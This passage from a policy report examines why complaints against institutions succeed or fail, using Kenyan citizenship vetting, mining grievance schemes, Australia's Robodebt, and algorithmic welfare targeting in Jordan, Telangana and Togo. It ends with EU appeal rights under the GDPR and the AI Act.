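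Namati's own reports are weak evidence on this point. *Power Up*, the report that contains the Kenyan chapter, draws on case studies and 95 interviews in three countries, according to Namati's *New Evidence on the Impact of Legal Empowerment*. One of the chapter's two authors helps to run the Kenyan programme. A companion report, Kitchell (2024), in *Grassroots Justice*, compares the methods of 30 organisations in 17 countries that combined casework with campaigns for wider reform. Case studies like these show how a campaign works but not how often campaigns succeed. Interviews with the officials who drafted the Kenyan decree would help.

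How much the decree changed is also in dispute. Ruto said that vetting would continue in a standard, local form using chiefs and biometric technology. Under the guidelines that followed, an applicant in the affected areas needs a chief's letter and thumbprint. The applicant's parents must come in person to give their own thumbprints, the chief must carry out a second check, and the criminal investigation and intelligence services must give clearance. Namati's *Broken Promises* (2025), a statement by six organisations, calls this another form of vetting, spread over a series of steps.

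A year after the decree, applications were moving faster. But according to Namati's *One Year After Vetting Decree, Millions Of Kenyans Still Denied Citizenship* (2026), most of the benefit had gone to new applicants, while people the committees had turned away had no clear way to reapply. The government had changed the rule without reopening the old decisions. The organisations are asking for an amendment to the Registration of Persons Act, since a later president could reverse a decree, and for an independent body to hear appeals over delayed and rejected applications.

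### Do grievance mechanisms contain protest?

Several scholars argue that complaint channels and similar schemes tend to have the opposite effect from the paralegals' work, splitting a shared wrong into separate cases before anyone can campaign about it.

Suppose the road agency has set its payment rate too low and underpaid 500 families by $200 each. Raising the rate for everyone would cost $100,000. Twenty families complain, and paying only them would cost $4,000. An agency that cares only about its budget will pay the 20, ask them to keep the terms private, and leave the rate alone. It can then report that it has resolved every complaint. Those 20 are likely to be the best informed and most persistent families, who might have organised the other 480.

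Owen and Kemp (2023), in *Corporate Responses to Community Grievance*, give the most detailed account of how this happens at mines, drawing on a decade of research with at least 20 mining companies at more than 50 sites. They describe a "pressure release", in which a company pays cash when anger threatens to stop production, and a "disconnected remedy", in which the company gives people something that does not address their complaint. After mine waste pollutes a river, for example, the company may hand out household water tanks. The tanks fall into disrepair and the river is still polluted. At Porgera in Papua New Guinea, rape victims who accepted a remedy under the mine's framework gave up their right to sue.

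Hönke (2017), in *Transnational clientelism, global (resource) governance and the disciplining of dissent*, argues more broadly that the schemes through which companies and governments invite people to take part in decisions help keep protest within the limits of technical management. The examples come from mining in Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa. Sinclair (2024), in *Undermining Resistance*, argues from research in Indonesia that companies use participation to contain conflict. In East Kalimantan, Rio Tinto paid for programmes to teach Dayak villagers settled farming, which fitted in with a large mine better than their shifting cultivation did.

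This research shows that containment happens, but it is weaker evidence of how often. Companies commissioned some of Owen and Kemp's work on confidential terms, so readers cannot check many of the cases, and the two researchers ask how widespread the patterns are. Participation does not always prevent protest either. Sinclair reports that groups in East Kalimantan took their campaign to Jakarta, Melbourne and London while the company's programmes were running. Paying everyone can fail to address a grievance as easily as paying one person privately. Owen and Kemp warn that companies may use blanket offers to avoid investigating particular claims.

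Part of the criticism is hard to answer, because some people object to the mine itself and not to the price offered for their land. A compensation desk can't decide whether the mine should go ahead, and a company that sends them there isn't addressing their objection. They need a political decision or a court ruling.

When people share a wrong that somebody could put right, their individual cases supply the proof for a collective claim. Kenya's vetting committees could dismiss one woman's story more easily than thousands of dated records. The Karama complaints led staff to a fault at the first examination that no single applicant could have identified. A mechanism can also be designed to find shared problems. Standow, Shivakumar and Rakini's *Local Worker Representation as a Catalyst for Effective Grievance Mechanisms* describes the Dindigul Agreement against gender-based violence and harassment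 in India, which puts a trade union at the centre of the complaints process. The union hears from many workers and can notice when they report the same problem. The article is a collaborative case study, so it is better evidence of how the arrangement works than of its results.

Whether complaints lead to a wider change depends partly on who keeps the records. An agency that wants to fix its rule can use its own register, as Egypt's ministry did. If it wants to keep the rule, somebody outside the agency needs the records, and secret settlements and waivers prevent that. Some people challenge a system without filing individual complaints. Pi and colleagues cite the British students who forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had graded their A-level exams. Their study lists individual restitution and changes to a system as separate outcomes, and getting one does not guarantee the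 other.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, shows that a faulty system can keep running even when many people win their individual cases. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, it asked them to explain the difference, sometimes for years long past. If they could not produce payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount each fortnight.

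Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. In simplified figures, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, in which he earns nothing.

- His true income in each benefit fortnight is zero, so he is entitled to 13 × A$550 = A$7,150, which is what he received.
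- His averaged income is A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight. That cuts the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, leaving A$100.
- The system concludes that Centrelink overpaid him by 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

He reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people on unemployment benefit have usually just lost work or are doing casual jobs. Michigan's fraud system made a similar mistake with quarterly pay.

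People who disputed a debt could ask the agency to review it and then appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, set aside a debt because the department had to prove it, and an average was not evidence of what the person had earned in any particular fortnight. Carney and other members made further rulings to the same effect. The government kept using averaging to raise debts until November 2019, two years and eight months after that first ruling.

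The rulings had little effect on the scheme, partly because each one decided only one person's debt and did not bind the agency in other cases. The tribunal also did not publish its first-tier decisions on social security, so other people with the same problem could not find them and use the argument. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where a published ruling would have carried more weight, but it accepted the losses and continued the scheme. The royal commission on the scheme, which reported in July 2023, criticised this failure to act on the tribunal's decisions.

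The government also had reasons not to look closely. It had expected the scheme to save more than a billion dollars. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead. Losing individual appeals also cost the government little. If 1,000 people each receive a debt of A$2,000 and ten of them win at the tribunal, the government loses A$20,000 and can still try to collect A$1.98 million.

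The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the whole scheme in 2017, criticised the letters and the poor help available to people, and recommended improvements, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful.

Only action in the Federal Court put the legal basis at risk. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and the government then reduced her debt to zero, which left little reason for her case to continue. Pi and colleagues list strategic concessions among the ways institutions respond to people who contest AI, and cancelling one plaintiff's debt fits that description. Another Victoria Legal Aid client, Deanna Amato, also sued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone,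 and eight days later it conceded Amato's case.

By then lawyers were also bringing a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Cancelling the debts of the named plaintiffs would not have ended the case. In May 2020 the government announced it would refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. It settled the class action that November for a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

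The government stopped the scheme without a court order, after its own lawyer had advised that the law was against it and with a public judgment close. The tribunal had found the same fault in its rulings, but the officials who lost those cases could not end the scheme, and nobody was required to report the rulings to those who could.

### What a channel needs to suspend a faulty system

Australia had bodies with some of the necessary powers, but no single complaint channel had them all.

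| | What it could examine | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| First-tier tribunal | One person's debt, including whether averaging could prove it | Cancel that debt |
| Ombudsman | The whole scheme | Recommend changes |
| Federal Court | The debts of the people who sued, individually or as a group | Give a binding ruling on the law |

The court's ruling would have been the most powerful, but it required a plaintiff with lawyers and a debt that the government had not yet cancelled. A channel that could suspend the system would combine the tribunal's low cost, the ombudsman's wide view and the court's authority.

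An inquiry needs a trigger that works before the harm has spread. At the invented benefits agency, 43 of 1,000 wrong refusals end in a correction, so each successful complaint stands for about 23 wrong refusals. Three successful complaints with the same cause would suggest about 70 wrong refusals, enough to justify an inquiry but not to prove a fault. A rule that three such rulings trigger an inquiry would have caught averaging in 2017 or soon after, provided someone recorded the reasons for the rulings and compared them.

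The inquiry must also continue after the agency has compensated the person who complained. Collective complaints help because a union, a legal aid office or a group of residents can stay in the case when one member settles. The World Bank's Inspection Panel already expects a request to come from at least two people. People should still be able to accept compensation. To allow this, the channel only has to treat the person's claim and the fault in the system as separate matters.

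Then somebody must decide whether the fault is serious enough to stop the system while the inquiry goes on. Stopping has a cost too, since some of the delayed decisions would have been correct. Let *e* be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, *h* the harm that one wrong decision causes during the inquiry, and *g* the cost of delaying one correct decision. Stopping does more good than harm when

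*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *g*, or *e* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *h*)

Suppose a false debt costs a household $400 in late fees and expensive loans, while waiting six months to collect a genuine debt costs the state $50. The agency should stop collecting if more than 50 ÷ 450, or 11%, of the debts are false. Refusals of rent help are different, because stopping them means paying people while the inquiry continues. If a wrong refusal does $3,000 of harm and a payment to someone who does not qualify costs $1,500, the threshold is 33%. These figures are invented, and an agency and its critics would argue over the real ones, but they suggest that a debt-collection system should be easier to suspend than one that grants benefits. In either case, the suspension should cover only adverse decisions, so that people the program approves still get paid.

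Reviewers can estimate *e* by re-deciding a random sample. If they find 30 wrong decisions in 100, the true share probably lies between 21% and 39%. That range would be enough to halt the debt collection in the example, but not to settle the question for rent help. There, the reviewers would need a larger sample and could send every refusal to a caseworker in the meantime. For this they need access to decisions that nobody has contested and to the rule the program applies. They don't need a sample if the rule is unlawful, as averaging was.

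The managers of a system should not be the only ones with the power to suspend it. The Australian government was a poor judge of its own scheme because it had already counted on the savings, and other managers can have the same conflict. An outside body could order a halt of, say, 60 days, during which the agency would have to show that the rule was lawful and the error rate acceptable, and either side could appeal to a court. Some halts could turn out to be false alarms, and campaigners could use the procedure to obstruct a policy they simply dislike. The time limit and the need for evidence would reduce these risks but not remove them. The power to suspend can also be used against the people complaining. When IFC's Board rejected the findings on Cambodian microfinance, it suspended the related complaints rather than the lending.

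After the halt, the next step is to reopen old decisions, which can be easier when the system was automated. Australia had computer records of the debts it had raised by averaging, so it could identify the people it owed and refund most of them without asking them to apply. Kenya's committees sent some applicants away without any documents, so those people have to come forward again, and many will need a paralegal to help them prove they were turned down.

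## Whether the lessons carry over to automated decisions

Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system were automated, but most of the evidence on what makes complaints succeed comes from road agencies, village committees and land offices, where people made the decisions. Using that evidence to design appeals against automated decisions is therefore reasoning by analogy.

### An argument by analogy

The argument has four premises:

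1. Development projects and automated decisions both involve large institutions deciding about people who have little power over them.
2. Complaints about development projects mostly failed for institutional reasons. People did not know of the channel or feared using it, the officer who took the complaint could not change anything, the agency judged itself, or nobody corrected the rule.
3. Complaints that led to a remedy did so because the channel had certain features, namely access, help from an advocate, power to change the decision, independence and correction of the rule.
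4. The institutional reasons for failure persist when a computer makes the decision.

If all four hold, appeals against automated decisions will tend to fail without these features and do better with them.

Institutions that run development projects are most like those that automate decisions about public benefits. A mother refused by Jordan's aid agency and a farmer underpaid by Nepal's electricity authority both face an office that holds the files and the money, and neither can go to a competitor. The comparison fits companies less well, because a person turned down by one lender can try another, unless both lenders buy their scores from the same firm.

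In some ways, people facing automated decisions are worse off than people affected by development projects. These projects often have a lender above the agency, and the World Bank can threaten to stop paying out a loan if an agency doesn't open its grievance mechanism. A benefits agency spending its own government's money has no such lender. Families along a road also know one another, while people a program refuses may never meet.

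There is good evidence that complaints failed for institutional reasons, because a single case can show such a cause. The authority in Nepal never formed its grievance committee, so nobody could complain to it, however valid the complaint. Cases like this don't show how common such causes are, and some complaints fail because the person was not entitled to anything.

The claim about which features made complaints succeed is the weakest of the four, and designers of appeals need it most.

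### Limits of the evidence on design

Most of the evidence consists of case studies and interviews. These are poor at showing which feature made a project succeed, because successful projects differ from unsuccessful ones in many ways at once. In Fez, a governor chaired the committee, the utilities took part, and outsiders were watching the project. Any of these could explain the committee's good results. To find out which mattered, researchers would need projects that had one of these features and lacked the others.

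Randomised trials can separate causes, but none has changed one feature of a grievance mechanism, such as who hears the complaint, while keeping the rest the same. Those in Liberia tested advocates in private disputes, those in Massachusetts tested advocates in hearings before a judge, and the ration-card experiment in India changed how people applied.

The case for some of these features is therefore stronger than for others. A complaint cannot succeed if nobody who sees it can change the decision, and no trial is needed to show that. But nobody has measured how much an outside reviewer helps when the manager is already willing to act on complaints, or how much an advocate helps when the form is already well written.

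Agencies that automate their decisions could run the missing trials, because they refuse thousands of people under the same rule and keep a record of each refusal. An agency could send half of the people it refuses, chosen at random, a letter naming the record that counted against them, and send the other half its usual letter. If 2% of people who got the usual letter eventually had the refusal reversed, compared with 3% of those who got the new one, about 3,800 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. A road project that receives 200 complaints would have too few to run such a test.

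### Jordan's cash transfers

The best evidence on whether the old reasons for failure persist comes from aid and welfare programmes that already use algorithms. Jordan's National Aid Fund runs one such programme, Takaful, which pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The government launched it in May 2019 with help from World Bank loans. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) gives the fullest account of how it works, drawing on 70 interviews, discussions with the Fund and posts in two Facebook groups. The interviewees were not a random sample, and Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the programme with universal benefits.

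The Fund first checks each household's eligibility against a registry that combines data from 37 government agencies. Among other requirements, the applicant must be a Jordanian citizen and the household must be below the official poverty line. More households qualify than the budget can cover. Over 400,000 applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

The Fund therefore ranks the households that pass. An algorithm estimates each one's income and wealth from 57 weighted indicators, including livestock, type of home, illness, and electricity and water use. If the applicant has declared an income above the estimate, the algorithm uses the declared figure. Owning a business valued at 3,000 dinars or above, or a car under five years old, rules a family out. The Fund enrols the poorest households first until the places run out, and tells the others that they are "not among the poorest".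 It has declined to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it described as "constantly changing".

A refused applicant can complain online, by phone or at a branch. According to the National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025), appeals go to a department within the directorate that runs the programme. Staff look up the application and the reason for refusal by the complainant's national identity number. An appeal can expose an error in the records, such as a listing for a car the family has sold. The procedure gives staff no way to set aside the ranking or change how it counts a household.

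"Fatima", a Jordanian widow in Amman, needed such a change. Her husband was Egyptian, and Jordanian law did not let her pass her citizenship to their four children. The algorithm counts only Jordanians, so it treated her as a household of one. The Fund refused her three times, and when she appealed online, it upheld the decision without saying why. Hiba, whose husband is Syrian, recalled an employee telling her, "your children are non-Jordanian, so we give you once and that's enough". Their records were accurate, so a reviewer who applied the rule correctly would have refused them again.

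Other applicants never reached a review. After his payments stopped, Misha'al, from the town of Dhiban, travelled about ninety minutes to the right office, found dozens of people ahead of him and went home. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 67% of applicants did not know the helpline existed.

The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, and had assigned 107 employees to the whole programme. Even if all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have had 934 to handle. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month. If each operator spent six hours a day on the phone for 22 working days a month, they would have had about three and a half minutes per call.

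The official results look excellent, but they don't show how many refusals the Fund reversed. The Fund reports that it received around 352,000 cases, including queries, between November 2020 and September 2024 and resolved more than 98% of them. Zawya's *Jordan*, which covers the Fund's annual report for 2025, says the Fund fully addressed all complaints that year. In an evaluation that the World Food Programme supported in 2021 and 2022, 97% of callers who reached an agent said they got the support they needed, but the evaluation also found delays and limited awareness of the system.

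The Fund told Human Rights Watch that it had stopped using the algorithm to set payment amounts after people complained that they were arbitrary and confusing. Payments now depend on family size and circumstances such as disability or old age.

Errors in this kind of formula matter more as the government finds new uses for it. The *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2026) from Jordan's Ministry of Planning describes a strategy that will use a "national welfare formula" and a new social registry to direct assistance. According to a World Bank (2025) factsheet, 150,000 people are expected to receive health insurance through an upgraded version of the formula. A family could then lose its insurance as well as its cash because of an error. *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (Ammon News, January 2026) reported that work had begun on transitional arrangements for the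 complaints mechanism. The registry, due by the end of 2025, had been delayed to June 2026.

### Ration cards in Telangana

In the Indian state of Telangana, a poor family with a ration card can buy rice for one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 rupees in the market. A family does not qualify if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, if a member has a regular job, or if its income is above a limit. Since 2016 the state has checked these conditions with a system called Samagra Vedika, which was first built for the police in Hyderabad.

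Samagra Vedika matches people to records instead of ranking them. It searches as many as 30 government databases and joins the records that seem to belong to one person, a technique called entity resolution. Amnesty International's technical explainer (2024) identifies the supplier as Posidex Technologies. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software has to accept close matches. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes how the system matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

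The government has said that it tags a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. Even with a low error rate, many of the people it excludes can still be eligible. If 20,000 of a million card-holding families own a car, and the software finds 95% of them but wrongly links 1% of the other families to one, it will link 28,800 families to a car, and about a third of them (9,800) won't own one.

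| | Own a car | Do not own a car |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds a car | 19,000 | 9,800 |
| Software finds no car | 1,000 | 970,200 |

The software is wrong about only 1.1% of families, but 9,800 of the 28,800 families it flags (34%) have no car. A stricter threshold that cut the false matches would also make the software miss more of the real car owners.

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The count starts two years before the state introduced the system, so the system cannot have caused every case. People who lost a card had to prove to officials that they were eligible. Officials could overrule the system only if they gave reasons and evidence.

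Syed Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, tried this route. The state cancelled her card in 2016, left her new application undecided for four years and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With help from a local organisation, ASEEM, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials conceded the mistake but then told her that her family's income was too high, although it was not, according to the investigation.

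The activist S. Q. Masood, who works with ASEEM, petitioned the state's High Court on behalf of people who had lost their ration cards. The High Court dismissed the petition in what the Supreme Court described as "a cryptic order", according to the text of its own order on Indian Kanoon. In April 2022 the Supreme Court told the state to carry out field checks on all the cancelled cards and to deal quickly with card holders' complaints, as Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported.

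By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a fresh check. It had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The investigation treats that rate as the minimum share of wrongly rejected cards, but the rate covers only people who had asked for a check and received an answer. Some of the roughly 1.4 million who did not ask may have had no right to a card, and others may have moved, died or never heard of the order. The state was also checking its own decisions, and Bee's case suggests that some officials looked for another reason to refuse.

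Winning in court did not always bring food. The High Court found two women eligible in November 2023, but they had to wait until the state next issued cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. When the state invited applications, it vetted them with the same system, as The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported. The 561,000 cards that followed were the first large issue in more than 11 years, according to Particle's *Telangana Launches 5.61 Lakh New Ration Cards in Single-Phase Drive*.

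The chief minister has since ordered a "unified card" that would hold each resident's welfare profile, with AI-based profiling to remove the "human interface" from welfare. The South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reported in July that ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation were asking the government to drop the plan and were still asking it to carry out the Supreme Court's order of four years earlier.

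### Novissi in Togo

Togo's Novissi programme sent emergency cash to people's mobile phones during the pandemic. Most recipients did not need an algorithm's approval. The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) reports that 572,852 informal workers in three areas received money between April and September 2020.

The government first used machine learning in the next phase, which it ran with the charity GiveDirectly. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that researchers trained an algorithm on a national household survey to estimate the wealth of areas 2.4 kilometres across, then used the estimates to find the 100 poorest cantons. Another model predicted individual phone subscribers' consumption from their phone use. According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), people registered by answering a short survey on a text menu, and those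 who qualified received monthly payments for five months. This phase had covered 57,000 people by April 2021.

A helpline can resend a lost payment or correct a mistyped number, but it's harder to see what it could do for a poor woman whom the model had classed as better off. In Telangana, Bismillah Bee could show that the car was somebody else's. Here the phone records might be accurate and the prediction still wrong, because some poor people use their phones much as richer people do. If the woman shared her phone with a better-off cousin, the records would reflect both people's use. To win, she would need other evidence, such as a home visit, and someone with the power to overrule the prediction on the strength of it.

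The public record of Novissi is mostly about accuracy and coverage. The World Bank planned to assess how many people the programme had wrongly included or left out, and its case study, *Novissi Togo*, compares the phone-based approach with other methods. Devex's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* reports $34 million paid to 920,000 people, a quarter of Togo's adults, and a $100 million follow-on programme with World Bank money. These totals do not show how many people who were refused money complained, or whether anyone changed a decision as a result, so Togo is better evidence of the obstacles a complainant would face than of how complainants fared.

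### Familiar failures and a new one

Most of the failures in Jordan and Telangana also occurred in earlier development projects. People did not know about the helpline, travelled to crowded offices, or argued with officials who were defending their own agency's decision. Nine of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed in Jordan suspected that connections decided who got paid, as villagers often do when a committee decides. This supports the claim that the old reasons persist. But campaigners and journalists investigated both programmes because people were already complaining about them, and a well-run automated programme would attract less of their attention.

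A new risk with automated decisions is that officials may trust the software more than the person complaining. Karusala and colleagues cite research suggesting that some complainants may defer to it too. In that research, vulnerable people's sense of AI's authority and of obligation was more prominent than scepticism or a feeling of injustice in fields such as lending and hiring.

Automated decisions also differ from manual ones in four ways that affect particular lessons: the repetition of errors, unexplained reasons, the role of vendors, and speed.

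### The same error thousands of times

A program with a faulty rule gets every similar case wrong, unlike a tired surveyor, who may miss one family and find the next. For example, the same definition of a household was an obstacle for every Jordanian woman with a foreign husband.

A fault is easier to discover when it affects more people. At the hypothetical benefits agency, 4.3% of wrong refusals end in a correction. If a surveyor's mistake affects five families and the same rate applies to each, there is about a 20% chance that at least one gets a correction (1 − 0.957⁵). If a faulty rule affects 400 people, at least one correction is practically certain. Someone still has to notice that the corrections share a cause, which is harder with software like Telangana's, where each false match involves a different pair of names.

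Some kinds of review are also worthless because a program repeats its decisions. A second surveyor walking the route might find the missing family, but running the same program on the same data produces the same refusal. This difference strengthens the lesson about correcting the rule and weakens any case for relying on individual appeals.

### Reasons that officials cannot explain

Masood told the investigators that people in Telangana used to get answers and guidance from local officials, who now "just don't know". The obstacle to explaining decisions was different in each of the three programmes. Jordan's Fund knew its indicators but chose not to publish them. Telangana's system refused Bee because it had linked a car to her husband, but officials could not see how it had made that link. In Togo the model relied on a statistical pattern, which might have meant nothing to an official or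 an applicant.

Agencies may have a motive for keeping a formula obscure. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested phone data on 535 phone-owning households in poor Afghan villages and found it nearly as accurate at identifying the very poorest as standard surveys of assets and consumption. The study also notes that a complex model may hide the logic of its decisions, which makes it harder for people to change their behaviour to qualify but conflicts with transparency.

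In Jordan, keeping the weights secret did not stop applicants from hiding assets. They guessed that cars counted against them, and an activist in one village had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name. Some applicants were probably hiding cars that would not have disqualified them, since the Fund says that about a quarter of recipients own one. The Fund could have told each family which records it had used without publishing the weights.

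The lesson about advocates applies less strongly when a system doesn't explain its decisions. Paralegals help largely by knowing the rules, as in Mbiuni, but they cannot quote a secret formula. ASEEM had to investigate instead, tracing a car through its registration number. The lesson about power applies more strongly, because a reviewer who cannot learn why the program refused someone needs the authority to judge that person's circumstances afresh. Landau and colleagues advise against using techniques that are incompatible with contesting a decision.

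### Systems that belong to a vendor

Telangana's IT department refused a request under the Right to Information Act for Samagra Vedika's source code and data formats because the company, Posidex, had "rights over" them. Posidex also declined an interview. The same Act helped poor applicants get ration cards in the experiment that Fox describes, but they were asking what had happened to their own applications, which the office knew. A claimant contesting an automated decision seldom needs the source code, but she does need to know which record the system matched to her. The state can require its supplier to display that record.

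Development agencies use outside firms too. A contractor may have drawn up the road agency's compensation list, but the agency can still read the list and add a name to it. When a vendor's software produces a decision, the officials legally responsible for it may be unable to see or change the rule the software applied.

This difference matters more for correcting the rule than for correcting a single decision. Telangana's officials did not need Posidex's permission to give Bismillah Bee a card, but they would have needed its cooperation to find everyone else the software had matched to a stranger's car. When a vendor is involved, it is therefore even more important that a complaint reach someone who can correct the rule, and part of the solution has to be in the contract. Landau and colleagues recommend that governments address contestability when they buy a system. A contract could require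 the vendor to show the records behind each decision, correct faults by a deadline and rerun past cases. An agency that signs without such terms may have to pay for them later, or find that it cannot get them.

### Speed

A program can refuse 10,000 people overnight. If 10% appeal and each review takes 45 minutes, one night's refusals create 125 days of work for a reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases. A procedure with four committees, each meeting monthly, could not keep up. At this speed, the lesson that complaints should start at the lowest level and move up applies less well, at least where the lowest level has no power over the program. The lessons about staff and about being able to suspend a system during an inquiry become more important.

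Frequent updates add to the problem. The World Bank is encouraging "dynamic" registries that move people in and out of programmes as their data change. A family might lose its payments in March, appeal in April and get an answer in July, after the agency has changed the formula's weights and ranked everyone again. The officer might then find that the family qualifies under the new formula and never ask whether the March decision was wrong, so nobody would calculate the four months of back payments the agency owed.

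Automated decisions can also be corrected quickly once someone with power decides to act. If Jordan changed its definition of a household, it could rank every stored application again the next day, without waiting for women like Fatima to apply a fourth time.

### Complaints that AI reads and writes

AI is also changing complaint channels themselves. Agencies can use it to sort and answer complaints, and people can use it to write them.

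Jordan's Fund already automates part of its complaint handling with ordinary software. Complaints from its website can go straight into a database, and the complainant receives a text message with a reference number. A language model could do much of the remaining work by reading free-text complaints, sending them to the right department and drafting replies.

Sorting complaints is the more promising use. A model could group thousands of them by probable cause, which a busy clerk will not do, and show, for example, that hundreds of women were disputing the size of their household. Staff would still have to check samples, including complaints the model had marked as routine.

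Automatic answers carry more risk. If someone complains that a record is wrong and a program replies after reading only that record, the reply will repeat the mistake. An agency could answer every complaint within a minute without reversing a single decision. Granting a complaint automatically is safer because the person has no reason to contest the result, though the agency might want to check for fraud.

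AI makes complaints easier to write, which removes a barrier for people who struggle with official language. Companies already sell drafting tools to patients whose insurers refuse to pay. The number of AI-written complaints is hard to establish, because a letter does not show who drafted it.

But reviewers' time does not grow with the number of complaints. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 complaints a month, 300 of them valid, and has just enough reviewers to handle them all correctly. AI tools then raise the number to 3,000, of which 500 are valid. If the reviewers take 1,000 at random, they will correct about 167 decisions instead of 300, even though more people with valid cases have complained. If a sorting program chooses the 1,000 and includes 400 of the valid complaints, the reviewers will correct 400 decisions.

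No reviewer would read the valid complaints of the other 100 people. Those complaints could well be the ones least like the letters the program was trained on, such as a spoken complaint that a clerk summarised in one line. In Jordan, 35% of the population has no mobile broadband, according to an industry estimate cited by Human Rights Watch. People without it are less likely to use AI to write their complaints, and a surge of letters from everyone else could push theirs further back in the queue. An agency could protect them by reserving some reviewers for complaints made in person or by phone.

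## Appeal rights against automated decisions

Agencies can reserve reviewers, keep old versions of a program or show applicants their records without waiting for a law. Those that don't want to will do only what the law requires, which differs widely between the European Union, the US federal government and individual states.

### Article 22 of the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations that process people's data by computer, whether they use machine learning or a simple formula. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing someone credit or benefits would normally count. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

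Under the contract and consent exceptions, the kitchen worker can ask for human intervention, put her side and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely instead on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect her. Article 22 does not list these measures, but the EU's Court of Justice took them to include the same three rights in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Her rights therefore depend first on whether legislators wrote them into the benefits law. In their guidance, the EU's data protection authorities interpret human intervention as a review by someone with the authority and ability to change the decision.

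The word "solely" could exclude many refusals, because an agency can have a caseworker sign each letter. Under the guidance, a token signature does not count as human involvement. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused someone a loan after seeing a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that estimated how likely the person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its formula, and the lender could not have explained it. The ruling may also apply to a program and a caseworker in the same office, but the case involved a score that one company sold to another.

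*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) also discusses the February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an understandable account of how the credit company had actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. The court suggested that the credit company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

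### Articles 85 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds two rights. The first, in Article 85, lets anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems. The authority must take complaints into account in its inspections, but Article 85 gives it no power to grant the kitchen worker her rent money.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on a high-risk system, a category that includes systems public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It applies even if a caseworker made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not.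 But it gives no right to a review or a new decision.

The Act might not cover the kitchen worker's case anyway. Its introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which probably describes a program that treats any payment in a month as that month's wage. Australia's Robodebt formula would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers such programs.

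Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. From 2 December 2027, those sections will apply to systems that decide access to essential services.

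Articles 85 and 86 are in a later chapter than the postponed sections. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that the amendment left unchanged any date it did not specifically address. On that reading, both rights have applied since August 2026. An agency could object that no system is legally "high-risk" yet, because the article defining the term was postponed. A court may have to settle the point.

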